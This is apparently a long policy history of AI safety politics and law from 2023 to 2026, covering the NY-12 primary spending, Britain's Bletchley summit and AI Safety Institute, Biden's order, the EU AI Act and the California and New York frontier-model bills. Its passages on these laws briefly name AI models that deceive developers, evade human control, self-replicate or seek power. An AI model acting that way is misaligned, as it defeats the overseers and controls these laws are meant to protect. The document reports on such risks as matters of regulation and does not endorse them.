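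The super PAC's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, used the label in January when he told City & State that Bores wanted "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters" (*Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*, 2026). *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, linked Build American AI, a sister group of Leading the Future, to an X account called "Doomers are dumb" and to a second account, "Jonathan Doomer", which posed as a frightened opponent of AI. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, the second account announced that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away and posted a picture of an assault rifle. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, people working for the industry thought a frightened extremist was so useful that they made one up. Johnston runs a group that campaigns against the industry's conduct, so he is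 not a neutral source.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. With most votes counted, Micah Lasher had 39 percent and Bores 35. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the main sums that outside groups and donors spent:

| Who paid | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, indirectly funded by Anthropic | For Bores | over $13 million |
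| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Lasher | at least $10 million |

The result is hard to read as a vote against AI safety laws, even though groups that favour them spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future and lost. Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He was also the favourite from the start, with endorsements from the governor and from Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race.

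Some of Bores's allies think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him close to winning. His chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent in November to 31 percent the day before the vote. But Lasher's also rose over the same months, from 61 to 68 percent, so both men gained as the rest of the field faded. The backlash also brought Bores a lot of money and favourable press coverage, and nobody can separate the effects.

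Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Winning may not have been its main purpose. A legislator in another state may see that sponsoring an AI law could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, and decide to work on something else. This deterrent effect is hard to observe because bills that are never introduced leave no record. However, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the Utah state senate on the same day as the New York primary. He had campaigned on resisting AI money, and the White House had pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency.

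### Opposition without the word "extinction"

Companies resist expensive rules whatever the reasons for them, which is the best reason to doubt that talk of extinction caused the opposition. In 2024 a cryptocurrency super PAC called Fairshake spent more than $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry whose complaints had nothing to do with human extinction. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *The Industry That Shared SBF's Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* that Leading the Future shares operational leadership with Fairshake and has copied its methods. The AI industry had seen those methods work, so it did not need warnings about extinction to prompt it to use them.

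The donors' explanations support the same conclusion. Lonsdale told CNBC that "crazy populists" and a "patchwork" of state rules threatened the technology. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, and that the fight might not have happened without it. If he is right, the community provoked its opponents by getting bills passed, and describing the same bills more tactfully would have done little to prevent the opposition. His account still gives existential-risk concern an indirect role, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety.

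The change of government explains much of the rest. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The second objection was to rules on bias and fairness. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. By then, any programme associated with Biden was in danger, including the US AI Safety Institute, which was created during his presidency.

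People who worked on bias and misinformation offer the nearest thing to a comparison group, since most of them never mentioned extinction and many disliked hearing about it. They did worse:

- The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied false information online, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and a Republican inquiry in the House.
- In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling research grants on misinformation and on diversity, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation.
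- In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told officials to delete misinformation and diversity from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The same plan recommended more research on how to understand and control AI systems, as well as government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

Britain's Labour government made a similar choice in February 2025, when it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

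Avoiding extinction and talking only about discrimination would not have protected an advocate in Washington in 2025, and such an advocate would probably have fared worse than one who talked about biological weapons. But Republicans had their own reasons for cutting work on misinformation, which many of them regarded as censorship, so we can't infer from those cuts how they would have treated an AI safety community that had kept quiet about extinction. Being associated with that work may even have hurt the community, because some officials seem to have connected "AI safety" with content moderation. Andreessen's manifesto listed "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" alongside existential risk, and Lutnick spoke of censorship while renaming a body that mostly tested models for dangerous capabilities.

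How a law is described affects how hard people fight it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name and called for a federal framework that would override state rules, except those on child safety. The administration did not want to be seen opposing child safety. Presenting a proposal as a way to prevent extinction gave it no such protection and made it easy to mock. The evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate of the effect, but the word "doomer" appears to have changed how opponents talked to journalists and to each other much more than it changed how many opponents there were.

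The evidence also only half supports the claim about politicisation. Sacks and Vance made suspicion of AI safety part of one administration's language, which is roughly what Critch and Krueger feared. But AI has not so far divided American voters by party as climate change has. Gold cites a Pew survey from late 2025 in which almost the same share of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. The sharpest quarrel of 2026 was in a Democratic primary between two candidates who both supported the RAISE Act, with AI companies' money on each side.

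## Why governments responded in 2023: Britain and the first safety summit

People who credit extinction warnings for governments' response in 2023 and people who credit policy fit both cite Britain. The British government is also one of the easier ones to study, because it acted first and its ministers and advisers explained their decisions in speeches, press releases and evidence to Parliament. In March 2023 it planned to regulate AI lightly and leave most of the work to existing regulators. By early November it had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, founded the first AI safety institute and persuaded the leading companies to let officials test models before release.

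### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

On 29 March the UK government set out its plans in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that the government did not at first intend to legislate, because rushing to do so might burden businesses. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, to AI in their own fields. The white paper mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence in a box about a proposed central team that would monitor risks no single regulator covered. Officials classed this risk as "high impact but low probability", and added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk.

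Two weeks later Ian Hogarth, an AI investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* asking AI companies to slow down. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that "God-like AI" could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Hogarth wanted the companies to cooperate, spend more on research into controlling such systems, and accept some government oversight. He also wrote that AI was already harming particular groups of people, and he did not ask readers to choose between the two concerns.

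On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for computing infrastructure and buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but they wrote far more about productivity, health care and competitiveness.

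On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that after some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that AI was as dangerous as pandemics or nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit and got each to agree to let the government examine new models before release.

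TIME's two sources seem to be referring to the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety did not publish it until 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or the sources may have confused two separate conversations. The UK government's official account, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), published on the day of the meeting, confirms that existential risk came up. It lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

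In June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models. His own staff were still trying to work out what that meant. TIME reports that the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the most valuable thing these companies own. The companies refused. Officials realised that they could run most of the tests through a chat window, dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. The companies did promise not to log the tests, as logs might have let them adjust their models to pass.

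On 18 June Sunak made Hogarth chair of the taskforce. Its job had changed since April. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research before the summit as a key focus for the coming months.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked in the Second World War. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had prepared it as Sunak's representative, described the results to MPs six days later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023):

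- All 28 countries that attended, including America and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- They agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, with Yoshua Bengio in the chair.
- Nine companies agreed to work with the G7 countries and a few others on testing their next models before release.
- Two more summits would follow.

China took no part in the testing agreement. Clifford said this was always the plan, because Western and Chinese AI companies did not serve each other's customers and Britain had no security cooperation with China to build on. He also told MPs that in the summer he would probably have been content with getting AI safety onto the international agenda.

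The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of unintended problems of control, but it did not mention extinction. Sunak had wanted roughly this wording. Two weeks earlier, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". On the summit's second day, he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

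### Four explanations

Observers have offered four main reasons for all this. Each leads us to expect something different in the record.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 made a leap in capability visible | Officials act when the new systems appear and say that the systems surprised them |
| Scientists and executives warned of extinction | Policy turns towards extreme risks soon after the warnings, and ministers cite them |
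| Advisers and staff had links to the AI safety community | They are in post before the policy changes, and it resembles what they had already proposed |
| Sunak wanted an international role | He favours things that foreign leaders can attend or sign, and avoids rules that might drive away investment |

The leap in AI capability is the most likely initial cause of the government's response. Ministers first announced the taskforce in a review of foreign and security policy on 13 March, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4 and before the pause letter. So the warnings of 2023 cannot have prompted it, but ChatGPT, released three months earlier, easily could have. The ministerial foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that startled America in 1957.

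Clifford gave MPs a similar account. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much, or $600 million to $6 billion. More investment reliably produced more capable systems, but neither the government nor the developers could predict what a given model would be able to do. He said Sunak had concluded that this was "the calm before the storm". If so, an official could want to test the next model without holding any view about superintelligence.

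But everyone who worked on the white paper and the April announcement already knew about ChatGPT, and they mainly wanted Britain to use more of it. The leap in capability explains why the government took an interest in AI better than it explains why that interest turned to extreme risks between late April and mid-June.

### How the warnings changed the taskforce

Warnings of extinction explain that turn better. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May, the meeting in Downing Street was three weeks later, and the extinction statement followed within a week. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, a commentary from early June, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) said that claims about an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, also listed "heightened concern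 around societal-scale risks" among the major developments since March in its reply to the white paper, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*.

In October Sunak said the £100 million was "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world", but his government had announced the same money in April for infrastructure and public services. People who feared extinction had to change the priorities of an existing programme rather than persuade the Treasury to find a new budget, which is usually the hardest part. Donelan had already said in April that the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability.

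Sunak gave his own reasons in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He read out the extinction statement in full, but also said that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders should act even though the risk was uncertain and unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious, particularly when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of it. This is close to Price's argument that a severe enough danger deserves attention even at a low probability.

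Speeches are weak evidence of motive, because politicians choose reasons they expect an audience to accept. But Sunak made the same point repeatedly, and it was the headline of an article he wrote a few days later, *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it* (Sunak, 2023). He had also asked about the subject in private, since according to the New Statesman (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Sunak would not have needed that briefing if he had only wanted a good line for a speech.

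The people the prime minister listened to ran companies that stood to gain or lose from his decisions, which gives some support to critics who think executives had too much influence over AI policy. The AI safety community can also claim some credit for his response, because the Center for AI Safety had arranged for those executives and hundreds of scientists to endorse a one-sentence statement that he could quote.

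### The advisers

The taskforce had several links to the AI safety community. A hostile report in Byline Times (2023) described one member, Paul Christiano, as an "evangelist" for effective altruism. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. His research organisation, the Alignment Research Center, was one of the taskforce's technical partners. Hogarth had publicly called for more research on controlling advanced AI, and as chair he could spend public money on it.

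The order of events gives this explanation less support. Hogarth took the job almost four weeks after the Downing Street meeting, so he cannot have brought about the policy change from inside the government, although Sunak or his staff may well have read the essay. Clifford is the only adviser whom the record clearly places inside the government before the change. According to a TIME profile, he helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, and the April announcement named him as its interim adviser.

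Clifford is hard to classify. IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns* reports that in June he told a television interviewer that even the short-term risks were "pretty scary" and that people could already use AI to create recipes for biological weapons. When newspapers reported that he expected AI to be capable of killing many people within two years, he replied that the headlines did not reflect his views. But he had made his career by investing in start-ups, and The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a campaign group's dossier on the summit's organisers, points out that Hassabis and another DeepMind founder had put money into his company. The dossier treats him as a friend of the industry, but someone worried about the influence of effective altruists could cite his warnings as evidence that he was too close to them.

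No published memo or message shows one of these people persuading Sunak to change course. Their influence is much easier to see in what the taskforce did afterwards. It tested models for dangerous capabilities, as the Alignment Research Center had done for OpenAI before the release of GPT-4. Ministers could instead have responded to the same fears by funding university research or appointing a committee of eminent people. Specialists who knew how to run the tests were available in the summer of 2023 partly because donors worried about extinction had been paying for that work.

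### A role for Britain

Sunak's ambition to lead is the best-documented motive. The joint statement of 24 May described Britain as "well placed to lead" international discussion of AI safety. Two weeks later he went to Washington to persuade President Biden that it was. He then pitched London as a potential global home of AI regulation, according to Reuters' *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth will head UK's AI taskforce* (2023). O'Malley (2023), in *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?*, called the summit an attempt to make Britain a major player in AI and to secure Sunak a political legacy.

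The government also hoped for an economic benefit. At the Royal Society, Sunak promised that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and Clifford wrote just before the summit that it was already doing so. This helps to explain why Sunak combined such a serious warning with the promise "not to rush to regulate". A law might have deterred the companies he was courting, whereas a summit and a testing team gave them a reason to talk to Britain.

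Sunak ended the summit with an embarrassing on-stage interview of Elon Musk. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* criticises him for not challenging Musk's claims about work becoming optional and AI replacing friendship, but judges that the summit achieved its aims. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* calls the interview "silly" but the summit a very good idea.

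Ambition alone does not explain why Sunak chose safety. The white paper had already called for Britain to "continue to lead the international conversation on AI governance", but gave existential risk only a few words in a box. Sunak could have pursued that ambition with a summit on AI in medicine, which he plainly enjoyed talking about more. But in May and June he found in safety a subject on which no other government had yet taken the lead.

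Much of the institute's work was secret, which also fits poorly with a mere search for prestige. Sunak has kept defending it since he left office. In an interview for a May 2026 *New York Times* report, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he repeated his 2023 line that companies can't mark their own homework. This is only mild evidence that he meant it, because a former prime minister has a legacy to protect.

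On the British record alone, the new systems got ministers interested, the warnings moved that interest towards extreme risks, specialists supplied the tests, and Sunak's ambition led to the summit. The relative effects of the new systems and the warnings are the least certain part of this account, because GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement all came within twelve weeks. Comparisons with earlier years and other governments help somewhat to separate these effects.

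### The same concern before 2023

Most of the conditions for Britain's 2023 response existed well before that year. Oxford and Cambridge had their institutes, the 2021 strategy included a passage on long-term risk, and ministers already called Britain a world leader in AI. Until 2023, none of this had led to a summit or to the testing of any unreleased model.

Sam Altman had already given a warning in 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Few politicians noticed. By May 2023 he ran the company behind ChatGPT, and Britain's prime minister wanted to hear his concerns. In Britain, as in the White House in 2016, the warnings seem to have needed a product to make them believable.

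### The same warnings elsewhere

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, six weeks before Sunak used it. Like Sunak, she proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. She also asked Parliament and the member states to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had put forward in 2021, and offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers. Unlike Sunak, she did not propose a testing institute.

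Sunak and von der Leyen both used the extinction statement to support plans they already had. Sunak had a taskforce and disliked regulation, while von der Leyen had a bill. This is evidence that policy fit explains what each of them did. The warnings also seem to have had some effect of their own, because both leaders proposed an international panel on AI science within months of the statement, and neither the British white paper nor the Commission's original bill had included one.

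The Biden administration announced its own AI Safety Institute during the week of the Bletchley summit. TIME puts the British institute's funding at about ten times that of the American one. China signed the summit's declaration, but Clifford told MPs that its domestic rules were already stricter than anything in the West, partly because a government that doesn't allow free speech needs tight control over what chatbots say. China's signature is therefore weak evidence that fear of extinction had persuaded Chinese officials.

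The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee spent the second half of 2023 studying large language models. Its members had seen the same products and heard the same warnings as Sunak, but they concluded in their February 2024 report that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and should not distract ministers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks, terrorism, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. They thought the government had focused too narrowly on high-stakes safety and might miss the economic benefits of AI.

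Yet the committee also recommended compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, and called it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies. Prime Minister Sunak took existential risk seriously and quoted the extinction statement, but he did not support a law. The peers thought the fear of extinction overblown and still asked for a stronger rule than he did, so people evidently did not have to believe in the risk to support strict tests. The peers did have an easier job, because they could recommend compulsory tests without having to pass a bill or keep the companies in London.

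### What lasted

By January 2025, according to TIME, the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their public release. It had recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it often did not disclose its results or whether companies had changed anything in response, so outsiders could not tell how much the tests had improved safety.

It had also survived a change of government. Labour won the July 2024 election, and the new ministers soon faced budget cuts. Hassabis returned to Downing Street that November to address Keir Starmer's cabinet. The *New Statesman* dates the government's commitment to AI, largely as a source of growth, to that meeting.

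On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the change in British policy a "sharp turn", though the institute's stated remit changed less evenly than that phrase suggests.

| Subject | At the founding, late 2023 | After the renaming, February 2025 |
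|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and cyber threats | Included | Kept, and now the main emphasis |
| Loss of control | Included, as the most extreme risk | Kept, with less prominence in ministers' statements |
| Bias | Included | Dropped |
| Misinformation | Included | Ministers ruled out work on "freedom of speech" |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Risks that Sunak named in his speech | A new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office |
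| Power to block a model's release | None | None |

According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute* overview, the institute's founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. Ministers narrowed that mission somewhat in 2025, mainly by reducing its coverage of present harms. Advocates who had wanted the institute to examine discrimination lost the most. The word "safety" was dropped from the institute's name, but nearly all the work that mattered to people worried about extinction continued.

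The institute funded work on loss of control even though the subject had become awkward to mention. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced systems under human control. The institute (still abbreviated AISI) now advertises more than £15 million in research grants alongside its tests of unreleased models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, previously advised the prime minister on AI. By May 2026, when the *New York Times* visited, other governments were treating the institute as a model, and the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI that resembled the British approach.

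Legislation has gone much less well. In February 2024 Sunak's ministers accepted, in their response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that every country would eventually need laws on AI, once governments understood the risks better. In its 2024 manifesto Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. By the end of 2025 ministers had still not introduced a bill on frontier models, although campaigners had briefed many MPs and peers in the hope of getting one.

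The testing therefore depends on the companies' goodwill. They agreed to it in 2023, when the prime minister was offering them a summit and light regulation, and it has lasted longer than many voluntary promises. But no British law requires a company to show the institute a frontier model before releasing it, and the institute has no power to stop the release if it finds something alarming.

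## What became law, and in which terms

Britain has no law on frontier models, but the European Union and three American states do, and President Biden regulated them by executive order for almost fifteen months. None of these measures defines the harm as human extinction. The state laws cover catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This seems to favour advocates who argue from smaller and more familiar disasters, although the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 did not mention extinction either, and the one he signed a year later refers more openly to losing control of AI.

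### Biden's order and what outlived it

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Alongside its sections on present harms, it covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning those that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were models that could help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The third example came directly from the AI safety community's concerns, but Biden's officials listed it beside two threats that security agencies already handled.

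The order required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), which was more than any known model had used at the time. They also had to report how they protected the finished models from theft and what their safety tests had found. The order did not set a threshold for deaths or the amount of damage.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he did not need a vote in Congress. Opponents complained that he had stretched a law about wartime supplies. Because Congress had not voted on the duty, President Trump could remove it with a signature, which he did on his first day back in office.

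The computing threshold in Biden's order survived because state legislators copied it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors it, and California and New York use the same number. The community therefore lost the order at the last stage of access, but part of its contents remains in state legislation.

### Systemic risk in Europe

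The European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models. One argument was that small firms cannot fix faults in somebody else's model when they build on it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation instead, partly to protect European developers. Under the compromise reached that December, the heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk".

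The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, can spread widely, and significantly affects the European market. That effect can arise because many people use the model or because it could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, which can include a single death.

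Loss of control appears in the Act only indirectly, in an introductory passage about unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves. The July 2025 code of practice, which explains how developers can comply, explicitly names it as one of four risks that signatories must assess for every covered model. The other three are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

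Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, chaired one of the groups that wrote the code, so he helped decide what companies must test for. The drafters at first put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list too, but later removed it. That gives some support to critics who say that extreme risks displace attention to present harms, although the Act itself still regulates AI used in hiring, lending and similar decisions.

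The code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The Act's duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

### The measures side by side

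| Measure | Harm named | Deaths or damage | Main duty | Supporters' argument | Opponents' response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health | No figure | Report large training runs and test results | America must manage AI's risks to enjoy its benefits | It stretched a wartime law and hindered innovation | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
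| EU AI Act, 2024, and code, 2025 | Systemic risk; the code names loss of control | No figure | Test models and reduce systemic risks | Firms that build on a model cannot fix its faults | It endangered European competitiveness | In force |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", or $500 million for cyberattacks and crimes by a model | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Companies should keep promises they have already made | It was speculative and would hurt start-ups and open models | Newsom vetoed it |
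| California SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophic risk, including evasion of control | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Openness builds trust and alerts officials to danger | States should not regulate how companies develop models | Newsom signed it |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with faster incident reports and a new state office | AI needs the equivalent of seatbelts | It would burden start-ups | Takes effect in January 2027 |
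| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 (engrossed text) | As in SB 53, with yearly independent audits | Safeguards should come before "a preventable catastrophe" | No House member voted against it | Starts in January 2027; audits from 2028 |

### What counts as a catastrophe

The definition in SB 53 is the one that matters most in America, because the other two states adopted it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

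- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Several large harms fall outside this definition. If a model contributed to 40 deaths in each of ten separate incidents, no incident would reach the threshold. Discrimination against a million job applicants would not count, and a crash in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Extinction would exceed the threshold if it came about in one of the ways the law covers, but the law does not require developers to examine it separately from an incident that killed 51 people.

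The definition uses the AI safety community's ideas about how a disaster might happen. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. They must report it even if nobody has been hurt, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A legislator who worried only about criminals using chatbots would have had little reason to include this requirement.

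### SB 1047 and SB 53

The two California bills come closest to a controlled comparison. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both and the legislature passed both, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

SB 1047 had become milder by the time it reached the governor. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version let a developer make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. That is very hard to do for a general-purpose model. By August the sponsors had settled for "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law, and the Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, as Fortune (2024) reported.

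The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was still much stricter than its successor, SB 53. The table compares the two.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Forbidden if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Switching models off | Developers must be able to shut down training and every copy they control | No duty |
| Standard the developer must meet | Reasonable care | Its own published framework |
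| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Damages | The attorney general could seek them, including punitive damages | None |

The change in the standard was probably the most important. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could argue in court that a company's plan was careless even if the company had followed it fully. Under SB 53, a company must write and publish a plan, and it breaks the law if it does not follow that plan. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a reply to the veto, thezvi, a supporter of the bill, described SB 1047 as mostly requiring companies to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That description fits SB 53 better, because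 SB 1047 also had a ban on release and a standard that outsiders could enforce.

The penalties also differed greatly. For a model whose computing power cost $100 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking its own framework before anyone is hurt, so the weaker law is easier to enforce in that respect.

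The wording changed less than the duties between SB 1047 and SB 53, and it changed in two directions. Wiener put "transparency" in the title of SB 53, and its findings emphasize public trust and evidence. But they also name loss of control as a catastrophic risk, while the findings of SB 1047 concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Newsom signed SB 53, so mentioning loss of control was not enough to make him veto a bill.

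In public debate, opponents could treat SB 1047 as an extinction bill whatever its text contained, because the political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored it and Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, among the researchers who criticised the bill. LeCun said it rested on an illusion of existential risk. Li was more concerned about its effect on academic research and on models that anyone can download.

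Companies had practical reasons to prefer SB 53. Under SB 1047, a developer's duty of care covered many modified copies of its model, including some that other people had modified. Meta, which published its models for anyone to download, had more to fear from that than from SB 53's requirement to post a document. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called it a step in the right direction.

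By then most large developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The California legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 and gave uneven reporting as a reason to make the practice compulsory. The act was a good example of policy fit because it required something the companies were already doing.

### What Newsom objected to

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor gave three main objections, none about extinction. First, the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". Second, the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and it held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. Third, he thought the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory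 analysis" of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He accepted that a state might have to act alone if Congress did not. He did not criticise the shutdown duty or the liability provisions, although companies had complained about both. Twelve days earlier, he had told a technology conference in San Francisco that he wanted to distinguish demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. That remark is the best evidence that the bill was hurt by its focus on speculative dangers.

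But SB 53 barely addressed Newsom's first two objections. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and reserves most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would still not cover a small, specialised model that was dangerous. It also applies regardless of whether a hospital or a student is using the model. Either Newsom had changed his mind about these features or they had never been decisive.

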